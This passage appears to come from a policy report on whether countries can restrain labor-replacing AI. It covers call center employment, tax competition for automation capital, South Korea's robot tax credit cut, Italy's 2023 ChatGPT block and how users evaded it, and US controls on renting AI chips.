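Call centers are the clearest current case because their work is easy to trade and AI can already do much of it. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call center employment grew for more than a decade, peaked in December 2023 and had fallen 5.3 percent by October 2026. Across 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent, and the latest fall was the steepest.

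The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. A comparison within middle-income countries adds some support for AI as the cause, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Before ChatGPT, call center employment there followed the same trend as other office and administrative work. Afterward, it stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing, whereas a general slowdown would probably have affected both.

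Companies in the industry expect further savings. TP, one of the largest operators, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. A center that relied only on people would have to lower its prices by a similar amount or offer something its competitors could not.

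Employment at contact centers and related businesses in the Philippines has nevertheless continued to grow. They added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figure comes from the industry's association, whose June report credited AI with a positive effect on the sector, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). Punongbayan also cites research in which AI assistance let support agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If this lowers costs, Philippine companies could gain enough new business to employ more people.

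The Philippine figures and the global decline are compatible. If rich countries are closing call centers, some of the work may be going to AI and some to people in places where labor is cheaper. Hiring in the Philippines might also have been faster without AI. The wider outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the original target, which would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, was too ambitious. Growth in 2025 was 3.7 percent, close to what the new target requires.

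The two-country example suggests another reason for caution about these totals. After a moderate improvement abroad, an exporter keeps all its service workers but earns less from each. This loss would show up in revenue per worker before it showed up in employment. The Philippine industry earned $40 billion in 2025, or about $21,000 per worker. If revenue per worker fell while employment kept rising, the country could be losing income because of AI.

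The example also assumes that displaced workers move easily into equally good jobs. Revelio Labs found that, among people in middle-income countries who left call centers for a different occupation, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Office work overall was growing in these countries at the time, so the problem was not a general lack of jobs.

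However, Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. Call centers may be an early sign of what other service exporters will experience, or they may be unusually easy to automate.

### Why the pressure grows

AI will have changed by the time a government reviews a restraint it adopts this year. AI can do a growing range of work, and the cost of using it for any given task is falling.

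The best-known measure of the range comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours for public models. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tested, although the lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

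AI has progressed more slowly on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers, as in coding and mathematics. Countries that export code are therefore likely to face the pressure before those that export management advice.

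A restrained country can become better off even when AI abroad improves a wider range of tasks. Suppose AI makes Foreign four times as productive in both services and manufactures. Relative costs in Foreign stay the same, so Home keeps its comparative advantage and all its service jobs, and its welfare rises from 50 to 70.7 because manufactures are cheaper. But if Home also adopted AI in services, its welfare would reach 200. Home therefore forgoes 129.3 through restraint, twice as much as when AI in Foreign improved only services. Home's voters would be better off than before but could still see that people in Foreign had gained much more.

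The size of the productivity gain matters as well. The table below returns to the case in which Foreign improves only in services.

| Foreign's gain in services | Home's welfare if it holds back | Home's welfare if it matches the gain, before *D* | Cost of restraint | Service workers Home keeps under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50 | 70.7 | 20.7 | All |
| 4-fold | 35.4 | 100 | 64.6 | About half |
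| 8-fold | 50 | 141.4 | 91.4 | None |
| 32-fold | 100 | 282.8 | 182.8 | None |

If the gain abroad is large enough, cheaper imported services leave Home richer than it started, even though it holds back. But the income Home forgoes by holding back keeps rising, and after the fourfold gain its restraint no longer protects any service jobs. *D* might rise too, since more capable AI can displace more people. Restraint remains worthwhile only if the harm it prevents grows as fast as the income it forgoes.

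The price of AI has fallen even faster than the range of tasks it can do has grown. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, a model could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

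A fall in the price of AI changes little for work that AI already does cheaply. On the $5 call that AI handles for 50 cents, a 13-fold fall raises the saving from $4.50 to $4.96. The effect is greater on tasks that AI can do but that people still do for less. If a task costs $40 with AI and $20 with a person, the AI price would fall to about $21 after three months and $11 after six at the average rate Roodman and Bye found, 47 percent a quarter. Companies abroad would then have a reason to switch, and a restraint that had made no difference for that task would begin to put domestic companies at a disadvantage.

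The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66 percent in the first quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter after two years. The costs of newly automated tasks therefore change most quickly. But to get finished work, a company also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs may fall more slowly than the price of an answer. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

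Even with that allowance, legislation moves slowly compared with the fall in AI prices. California's study of AI and hiring, for example, is due fifteen months after the governor signed the state's new workplace laws. If the price trend continues, AI of a given ability will cost about one twenty-fifth as much by then as it did at the signing.

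## Capital, tax revenue and relative size

Foreign competition could weaken a country's restraint on automation even if the country traded no goods or services, because investors can move their money abroad. A company that cannot automate at home earns less there, so its owners may make their next investment in a country that allows automation. Workers at home would then have less equipment, and the government would have less capital to tax.

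### How governments compete for capital

*Tax Competition for Automation Capital* (Kato and Loebbing, 2023) studies this pressure in isolation, using a model in which capital can cross borders but goods cannot.

Firms produce in two steps. First, they carry out a range of tasks. Some require workers, but in the rest machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms then combine the results with other equipment to make a finished product. The machines in the first step are automation capital, because they replace workers. The equipment in the second step is non-automation capital, and firms need more of it when they complete more tasks. Investors can put money into either kind.

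Each government sets a tax on each kind of capital and a tax or subsidy on labor. It chooses them to maximize a weighted sum of wages and capital income, with more weight on wages.

If capital cannot leave the country, the government taxes away everything its owners earn from it and uses the revenue to subsidize wages. When automation technology improves, firms are willing to pay more for capital, and the government raises the capital tax by the same amount. Employers pay less for labor because they have a cheaper alternative, but the subsidy grows by more than that, so wages including the subsidy rise.

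The result reverses when two countries compete for the same capital. A government that raises its tax drives some capital to the other country, so both keep their rates low. Two identical countries each end up with this tax on a unit of capital:

t = δ(3 − 1/φ)

Here φ is the weight on wages, between one-half and 1, and δ measures how quickly costs rise when capital crowds into one country, for example because computing capacity runs short. The formula does not include the productivity of machines, so neither government raises its tax when machines improve. As a result, owners keep the gain and wages fall.

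The table shows the results of these equations for illustrative numbers. Each country has 10 units of capital per worker, both governments care only about wages, and automation capital becomes twice as productive. In the paper's notation, α = 12, β = δ = γl = 1, and γx rises from 1 to 2.

| | Tax per unit of capital | Employers pay per worker | Subsidy per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker |
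|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cannot move, before | 7 | 8 | 70 | 78 | 0 |
| Capital cannot move, after | 8 | 4.5 | 80 | 84.5 | 0 |
| Capital can move, before | 2 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 50 |
| Capital can move, after | 2 | 4.5 | 20 | 24.5 | 60 |

Total income rises by 8 percent in both cases. With mobile capital, the wage falls by an eighth, even though both governments care only about the wage. A government that also valued capital income would count the change as a loss only if it gave wages more than about 74 percent of the weight.

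### What a restraint does in this model

In Kato and Loebbing's model, governments never tax automation capital more heavily than other capital, whether or not capital can move. With equal taxes, firms put each unit of capital where it produces most, and the government can share the larger output through the wage subsidy. The robot taxes discussed earlier narrow pay gaps between different kinds of workers, but all workers in this model are alike, so that reason for a robot tax doesn't apply.

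The same equations show what would happen if one country restrained automation anyway. Suppose that, after the machines improve, it raises its tax on automation capital from 2 to 5.75 and keeps the tax on other capital at 2. The share of tasks done by machines falls from 67 to 50 percent, and employers pay 6.1 per worker instead of 4.5. But a quarter of the country's capital leaves, and most of it is capital that never replaced workers. Other capital falls by two units per worker, and automation capital by half a unit. The government collects less tax and has to cut the subsidy from 20 to 16.9. Including the subsidy, the wage is 23, compared with 24.5 without the restraint.

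The government could keep the capital at home by cutting the tax on other capital to 1.5 and setting the tax on automation capital at 5.25. Machines would then do 62 percent of the tasks and the wage would be 24.2. The government can therefore still restrain automation when capital is mobile, but it has to compensate investors for the restraint, and that money can no longer go to workers.

If both countries imposed the first version of the restraint, capital would have no reason to leave either one, and the wage would rise to 29.2. Most of that gain comes from taxing capital more heavily, which neither government would risk alone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise notes that capital taxes would often require international cooperation because capital is far more mobile than labor, and treats this as a practical obstacle to taxing computing hardware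 and robots.

### Testing the assumptions

More governments would intensify the competition. Extending the formula to *N* identical countries gives a tax of δ + δ(2 − 1/φ)/(*N* − 1). In the illustration, the tax would fall from 2 with two countries to 1.1 with eleven. Kato and Loebbing find that a larger country sets a higher capital tax than a smaller one, though better automation still lowers wages in both. The United States or the European Union could thus sustain a higher capital tax than the Philippines.

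Perfect substitution matters more because when a machine can take over a worker's task completely, a cheaper machine directly lowers what employers will pay for labor. In Kato and Loebbing's model, wages rise when non-automation capital becomes more productive instead, even if capital can move. AI that assists workers may have an effect closer to this, so the bleak result applies to labor-replacing AI, not AI in general.

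The model also overstates how well workers would do without capital mobility. In the model, owners of capital keep supplying the same amount even when they earn nothing from it. Real investors would save less or stop replacing worn-out machines, so a closed country could not tax capital so heavily for long.

The most serious objection to the model is that no country in it has a port, a skilled workforce or a group of customers that investors cannot find elsewhere. Only the crowding cost δ limits how much capital moves to the country with the lower tax, and doubling δ doubles the tax that governments can sustain. Local advantages would also let governments sustain a higher tax. For instance, a warehouse robot has to be near the shoppers it serves, so its owner will accept a fairly high tax before moving it.

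Some evidence suggests that such advantages matter more than taxes. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, cites an analysis in which other location factors outweighed taxation, and notes that the measured influence of taxes shrinks once researchers correct for journals' tendency to publish striking results. For AI, one such factor is people's ability to learn and adapt to the technology. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, urge governments to invest in that ability.

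But AI itself may be less tied to a place than earlier machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) separates the income from AI hardware, which a government can tax where the servers are, from the model owner's markup over the cost of computing and labor. For illustration, the simulation sets this markup at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, and it assumes that this income can move between countries wherever the servers are. A country could therefore attract data centers and still collect little tax on the most profitable part of the business, unless it taxed AI where customers use it.

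### Rich and poor countries

Capital can also leave a country that places no limit on automation. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund working paper, models a rich region and a poor one that differ only in overall productivity. Output per person is initially 15 times as high in the rich region. "Robots" in the model stand for AI and any other technology that closely substitutes for labor.

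Higher wages give firms in the rich region more reason to use robots. The ratio of robots per worker in the two regions equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ, which measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region and σ is 3, it uses 1,000 times as many robots per worker as the poor region. It therefore gains more when robots improve. With σ at 3, doubling robot productivity eventually raises the rich region's output per person by about 39 percent, and the poor region falls further behind.

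The poor region also loses capital for a time, because its savers lend to the rich region, where returns are higher. Its output falls as a result. Wages drop in both regions, but further and for longer in the poor one. In the long run, the poor region produces more than before, and interest on its foreign assets lets it consume more than it produces. Closing the border to capital would prevent most of the temporary damage, but also almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

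In a version with two goods, as in the two-country example above, the poor region can become permanently poorer through its terms of trade if robots replace unskilled workers and the region exports what those workers make. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price change would help the poor region. AI that can write software before it can clean hotel rooms might therefore affect poor countries quite differently from industrial robots.

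The model applies to restraint only by analogy, because its poor region automates less due to cheap labor, not a law. A rich country that restrained automation would also offer investors lower returns on the new technology, so some of their savings would go abroad. In both cases, people who own capital can share in the gains from automation elsewhere, while people who live on wages mostly cannot.

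*Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) reaches a more extreme result. In its model, robots move freely to whichever country uses them most productively. Only that country can keep growing through automation, even if its advantage is slight, while the others invest in it and stop growing. In data on 62 countries from 1994 to 2019, faster growth in robot numbers accompanied faster economic growth in countries that already had many robots per worker, but the link was not significant elsewhere. Part of the link could arise because growing economies buy more robots.

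In practice, robots have been less concentrated than the model would suggest. Alonso and colleagues report that middle-income countries had about 5 percent of the world's industrial robots in 2010 and almost 24 percent by 2016, largely because of China. Poorer countries may find it harder to do the same. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect low-income countries to gain less growth from AI than advanced economies, even if they prepare better and get better access to data and technology.

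### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea provides rare evidence of what happens when a government makes automation slightly more expensive. Since 2002 it had given companies a tax credit for buying automated equipment, including industrial robots. In 2018 it cut the credit from 3 to 1 percent of the purchase price for large companies and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones. The credit for small companies stayed at 7 percent. For a medium-sized company buying $100,000 of equipment, the credit fell from $5,000 to $3,000, which raised the net price by about 2 percent. Some newspapers called the cut a robot tax, although the government was still subsidizing robots.

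Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) used the cut as a natural experiment in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. The government that came to power in 2017, after the president's impeachment, cut the credit to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete. It was not responding to changes in robot use, so later changes in robot use are more likely to be a result of the cut.

The study compares Korean industries with the same industries in Japan from 2014 to 2021. The two countries had similar incomes, both used many robots, and their robot installations moved in parallel before 2018. Afterward, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year relative to Japanese ones, according to the version in Braun's dissertation. An estimate using another statistical method also showed a fall but was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Within Korea, installations fell most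 in industries where the cut affected the largest share of companies.

Company accounts show that affected companies reduced investment by about 3 percent of their total assets, relative to similar companies that kept the full credit. The whole reduction came from companies with limited access to finance, which cut investment by about 5 percent of assets. Financially stronger companies kept their total investment steady, but Braun infers that they spent less on automation and more on other equipment. The accounts do not list robots separately.

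Employment changed much less than robot installations. The average affected company employed 2 percent more people than the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Financially stronger affected companies employed about 4 percent more, but their wage bills did not rise significantly, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. The 2025 version had reported higher employment across affected companies as a whole. Kang and colleagues, who also studied the reform, found a similar employment increase of 3.8 percent among companies with revenue of 50 billion to 200 billion won, along with lower earnings per worker.

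A 30 percent fall in installations is a surprisingly large response to a 2 percent rise in price. Braun cites a precedent, a study in which investment fell by 17 to 20 percent after the end of a depreciation benefit that, by her calculations, would be worth slightly less than the Korean credit cut. But only about a quarter of large Korean companies used the automation credit. The same government also reduced large companies' research credits and raised the corporate tax rate on the largest profits, and the comparison with Japan cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of cutting the automation credit.

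The study also does not follow companies abroad. If a Korean manufacturer installed a robot in its Vietnamese factory instead of at home, the data would show less automation in Korea but not that the work had moved.

Other Korean evidence makes it harder to conclude that fewer robots mean more jobs. Park and Shin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, compared Korean companies that adopted robots or AI with similar companies that did not, and found that the adopters increased permanent or temporary employment. They did not measure effects on other companies, so some of those jobs may have come from competitors, as happened in the French and Spanish studies. Holtmann and colleagues studied companies that bought fewer robots because of a tax change, and those companies may have skipped the robots that would have done least for growth.

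In 2021 South Korea merged the automation credit into a general credit for business investment. The basic rates remained 1 percent for large companies and 3 percent for medium-sized ones, and the government raised them temporarily in 2023. The argument over robot taxes has continued. Lee Jae Myung, now the president, proposed a charge on AI and robots while in opposition. In The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot*, Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US policy institute, called instead for a 10 percent investment credit for companies of every size. They argued that a country with a shrinking workforce shouldn't discourage automation.

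### From a tax credit to a ban

Korea's cut to the credit stopped only purchases that were barely worth making. A robot that had cost a medium-sized company $95,000 after the credit now cost $97,000. The company would cancel the purchase only if the robot was worth between those two amounts to it, so it lost at most $2,000 by going without. A ban would also stop the company from buying a robot worth $300,000, and it would lose more than $200,000.

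This helps explain why sales and profits rose at financially stronger Korean companies after the cut. The rise suggests to Braun that the credit had encouraged wasteful purchases. South Korea had more robots per worker than any other country, so the last ones bought may have added little. A ban is unlikely to have the same effect, because it would remove the most useful machines along with the least useful.

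Companies would also have far more reason to leave, since few would move a factory to save $2,000 on a robot but many might move one to save $200,000. The Korean case shows that companies buy less automation when its price rises, and that employment may rise only a little. A government cannot use it to estimate how many jobs a ban would protect or how much capital a ban would drive out.

### Relative size and power

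A restraint can also reduce a country's relative power. If its economy grows by 2 percent a year while a rival of the same initial size grows by 5 percent, it will be only about 75 percent as large as the rival after ten years. If the rival spends 2 percent of output on defense, the slower country has to spend 2.7 percent of its own output to match that budget. It also has a smaller market to offer in trade talks and less money for aid and loans. A government that fears its rivals might therefore drop a restraint even if voters were content with their incomes.

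Mobile capital can widen the gap. In the two-government illustration, the country that restrained automation without compensating investors collected 16.9 per worker in tax, while the rival that received the departing capital collected 25. The restraint would hurt the government's finances more than residents' incomes. Total income per worker differed much less, at 80.5 and 87, because owners in the restrained country still earned money on their capital abroad.

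Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader form of this pressure in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as AI becomes more competitive than people at most work, decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not. For example, a company that insists on close human oversight may act too slowly to survive. For countries, this implies that no state could maintain broad restraints for long unless its rivals did the same.

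One reply is that few restraints would be broad enough to cause such a gap. If a law covers industries that produce 5 percent of national output, and AI would have doubled their production, the country forgoes a one-time gain of about 5 percent of output, not 3 percentage points of growth every year. A government can also exempt defense and research. The argument is strongest when a restraint covers most of the economy, and for countries such as the United States and China, whose security depends partly on their relative size. Smaller countries already rely on allies and would do so with or without a few more points of growth.

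Another reply is that the rival might not keep growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. If mass displacement led to strikes or political upheaval, the faster country might not sustain 5 percent growth for a decade. This is possible, but too uncertain for a defense ministry to rely on.

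Kulveit and colleagues do not advise governments to give in to the pressure. They warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, instead of on its citizens' labor, would have little incentive to represent those citizens. A government that abandoned restraint to keep up with a rival could therefore become more powerful abroad while its people lost influence over how it used that power.

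## Ways around a national limit

The pressures described so far apply when a restraint keeps AI out of the work it covers. But a company barred from using AI at home can often buy the same work from abroad, and its employees can open a foreign chatbot on their own phones. As a result, a restraint can stay in force with few jobs left to protect.

### Calculating leakage

Leakage is *A*/*R*, where *R* is the AI work that a rule prevents at home and *A* is the part of that work that AI does abroad instead. If a rule prevents 100 units of AI work at home and AI does 60 of them abroad, leakage is 60 percent.

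Only some of the other 40 units go to domestic workers. Suppose companies send 10 to people in lower-wage countries and drop another 5 because human labor costs too much. Domestic workers then do the remaining 25, a quarter of the work the rule was meant to save for them.

Secret use at home makes the result worse. If 20 of the 100 units continue without the authorities' knowledge, the rule has prevented only 80. If 60 units still reappear abroad, leakage is 75 percent, and at most 20 units remain for people anywhere. A government that relied on companies' own reports would still calculate leakage of 60 percent.

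Measuring leakage would also require knowing how much AI work would have gone abroad without the rule. If foreign suppliers sell the country 90 more units of AI work after the rule, but would have sold 30 more anyway, only 60 units count as leakage.

### Buying the work from abroad

The simplest way around a restraint is to buy a finished service from a foreign firm that uses AI. A retailer can hire an overseas call center, or a publisher can order a translation from abroad, and the invoice need not mention AI. Both companies may be obeying the law, since the restraint covers only work done within the country.

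This kind of trade is already large. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Digitally Delivered Services Trade Dataset* includes cloud computing, online finance and remote professional advice. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook 2026* (2026) puts exports of digitally delivered services at $5.26 trillion in 2025, up 10 percent from 2024. That was 55 percent of all services exports and 15 percent of exports of goods and services combined. Most other services exports were travel and transport, which AI cannot deliver over a network.

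*Digital economy and technology* (2026), from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, gives a similar share, 56 percent, for services that companies could deliver digitally, whether or not they do. In the least developed countries, the share is only 15 percent. Neither figure measures the share of a country's jobs that is exposed, because most service work never crosses a border. But companies already know how to buy a wide range of office work from abroad.

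Authorities can see the payment and usually the type of service, but not how the supplier produced it. Trade statistics don't record this either, so the WTO made an experimental estimate for the European Union from surveys of companies' AI use. In telecommunications, computer and information services, the AI-enabled share of exports rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2024. In other business services, which include research and professional work, it rose from 10 to 18 percent. "AI-enabled" covers AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them, so an inspector could not use even these figures to decide which imports to stop.

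To close this route, a government would have to make buyers obtain declarations from their suppliers and have some way to check those declarations abroad. Subcontracting makes them harder to check. A call center in Manila might use people for most calls but send the overflow to an AI company in a third country, without its customer finding out. A charge on imported AI services would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

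A company can also move a department to a foreign subsidiary and use AI there. This is easier for authorities to detect, because the company lays off staff, opens an office and makes payments to its subsidiary. But moving a department is generally legal, and companies have other reasons to do it. To prevent it, the government would have to restrict offshoring itself or apply its limit on AI to the company's operations worldwide. A worldwide rule would still not cover suppliers the company does not own, and it would put the country's multinationals at a disadvantage.

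Moving a department abroad has a fixed cost, so it suits large companies best. Suppose a call costs $5 with a domestic agent and $1 with AI abroad, and moving a department costs $4 million. A bank with 2 million calls a year would save $8 million annually and recover the cost in six months. A chain of shops with 20,000 calls a year would save $80,000 annually and need 50 years. But the chain could hire an existing foreign supplier with almost no setup cost. Small businesses therefore wouldn't need an exemption from the limit, and a rule against moving departments wouldn't stop them from using AI abroad.

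AI can sometimes reduce offshoring. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) notes that automation can make it less necessary to outsource certain services. For example, a company with cheap AI at home has less reason to pay a foreign call center. If a country forbids that AI, some of its jobs may go to foreign workers whom AI would otherwise have replaced.

### Using AI in secret at home

The remaining routes bring AI to workers inside the country. An employee or a company's software can use a foreign model over the internet. The authorities can block the provider's website, order the provider to refuse local customers, or look for payments to it. But they usually cannot read the encrypted traffic, so they can't tell whether a user is replacing workers or doing something unrelated. Blocking one provider also does little about other software that uses the same model in the background.

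Using an open-weight model may create no traffic to block, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025, people could still download the company's R1 model and run it privately. To enforce a ban on private use, inspectors would need access to companies' computers or to records of rented computing power.

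Employees may also use AI without permission on personal devices and accounts, so even their employer doesn't know. A government could make employers liable for this, but employers would then have to watch their staff more closely. California's 2026 workplace laws, by contrast, restrict some forms of surveillance.

These secret uses threaten jobs less than purchases from abroad do. An employee who drafts reports with a forbidden chatbot still has a job, although the company may eventually need fewer people to write reports. An employer that replaces 500 call-center agents with AI can hardly hide it, because 500 people leave the payroll while calls are still being answered. A human-staffing rule is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on access to AI, since inspectors can compare the number of calls with the number of agents without examining any software. However, they can't make this comparison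 if the company sends the calls abroad.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a ban made ChatGPT inaccessible in Italy from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that OpenAI was unlawfully collecting and processing personal data. The authority wanted to protect privacy, not jobs, but because the ban was sudden and applied to only one country, researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

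*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared Italian users with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it began. Overall, the block had no significant effect on how often Italians produced code or how much of it project owners accepted, but Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests).

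Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later differed from the average. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers faulty code that they struggled to correct, though it may just have distracted them. The effect shrank within days, perhaps because some of these users had regained access to ChatGPT.

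Italians looked for ways to regain access. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through another country, so that a website sees a foreign address. On the first working day after the block, interest in VPNs on Google's 100-point search index was 52 points higher than estimated without the block, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. The search figures measure interest in VPNs rather than use, for which Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data.

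Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), had reached a more dramatic conclusion. Using data on about 8,000 users, they reported that output, measured by software releases from users affiliated with an organization, fell by half for two working days and then recovered. They thought programmers had lost time finding a way around the block. However, these users made releases on only about 2.4 percent of days, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaced this version, so the halving is not a reliable estimate of how much a ban would reduce output.

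Later work has not settled the question. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds that productivity among software developers in Italy fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the country's block on ChatGPT began. It also shows that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once the block ended, which supports the idea that people had wanted VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

Evasion makes such estimates too small. If a share *c* of users keeps access, the average effect is 1 − *c* times the effect on those who lose it. For example, if a third of the developers had evaded the block, an average fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of about 13 percent among the rest.

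Financial analysts seem to have complied more fully. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies and could still use ChatGPT. During the block, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than the foreign ones. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also used software that detects AI-written text and found that the analysts in Italy were using less AI.

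Analysts could also use VPNs, but Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that while a private person can install one in minutes, many companies forbid them on office computers. A ban can therefore change behavior in supervised workplaces even when individuals evade it easily. In this case, compliance gave foreign competitors an advantage, and a larger share of the forecasts about Italian companies came from people outside Italy.

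Investors also paid more to trade during the block, as the gap widened between what buyers offered for a share and what sellers would accept, especially for companies with few analysts or few foreign investors. Investors were less affected by the loss of AI at home when they could get information from abroad. Leakage has the same mixed effect in other industries. It protects customers from the cost of a restraint but takes work from the people the restraint was meant to help.

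Shares in Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the block, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of the research. This figure measures stock returns, though it happens to match the productivity estimate in *Beyond Code*. The lost month alone can't explain a gap this large. If a company is worth 15 years of profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6 percent. Investors may have feared longer or wider restrictions. Bertomeu said that regulators in France, Germany, Spain and elsewhere were discussing whether AI complied with privacy law, according to WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023).

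*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* calls the Italian effort flawed because regulators did not recognize what was distinctive about the technology. In practice, the block covered only ChatGPT, so programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also relied on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and few companies had reorganized their work around it. A country that blocked today's far more capable models would lose more, and people would have more reason to evade the block. The Italian case shows how quickly users look for a way around a ban, but the block was too short and came too early to show how many jobs a lasting one would protect.

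### Chinese companies and rented chips

Companies can also get around a rule by renting what they are not allowed to buy. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but the controls covered shipping the chips, not using them over a network. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes how Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia that had bought American chips legally. This is regulatory arbitrage, since locating the chips outside China put the same computing outside the rules.

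The US government took about four years to address the practice. It began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. In November 2023 it required a license to export them to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to an office in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). After the Trump administration decided in 2025 not to enforce a separate chip rule, it was unclear how the controls applied to those foreign offices. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that exports to them still required a license. The guidance let data centers keep running chips they already had, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

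US export controls began to cover rented computing power on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, said the rule was meant to stop buyers from evading the limits through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centers that use the controlled chips now need a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The operators must also identify their end users. The rule adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion.

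It is too early to know how well the rule works. But the United States can threaten to cut off the American chips that foreign data centers depend on, and few other governments have that advantage. A country that limits labor-replacing AI in its own economy usually has no such leverage, so it can't make a data center operator in Malaysia report which of its customers are answering calls for banks in Rome or Manila.

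The government does have authority over the banks, whereas the United States has none over Chinese laboratories. The government could therefore restrict the company that buys the service, wherever the computing takes place, but it would still have to find out what the company had bought. Large AI contracts would be easiest to trace. A few cents' worth of AI inside an ordinary service would probably go unnoticed, much as the US rule leaves out customers who use less than a "significant" amount of computing power.

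### Work that is hard to buy abroad

Leakage is low when the work has to happen where the customer is, as with bathing patients or clearing restaurant tables. A limit on robots in such work can protect jobs for as long as people in the country are willing to pay for it.

A private labor contract can limit automation along entire coasts without a national rule. For example, the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. In February 2025, its members ratified a contract that bars fully automated equipment until September 2030 and protects existing jobs when employers introduce other new technology.

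Shipping companies and terminal operators pay the cost of the limit first and pass some of it on to importers and exporters. The amount for each product may be tiny. If automation would save $30 on a container that holds 6,000 pairs of shoes, the limit adds half a cent to each pair, and shoppers will not notice. But for an exporter of animal feed worth $3,000 a container, the same $30 is 1 percent of revenue, and the exporter may complain. Some cargo can go through Canadian or Mexican ports, but a container bound for a warehouse in New Jersey has few convenient alternatives.

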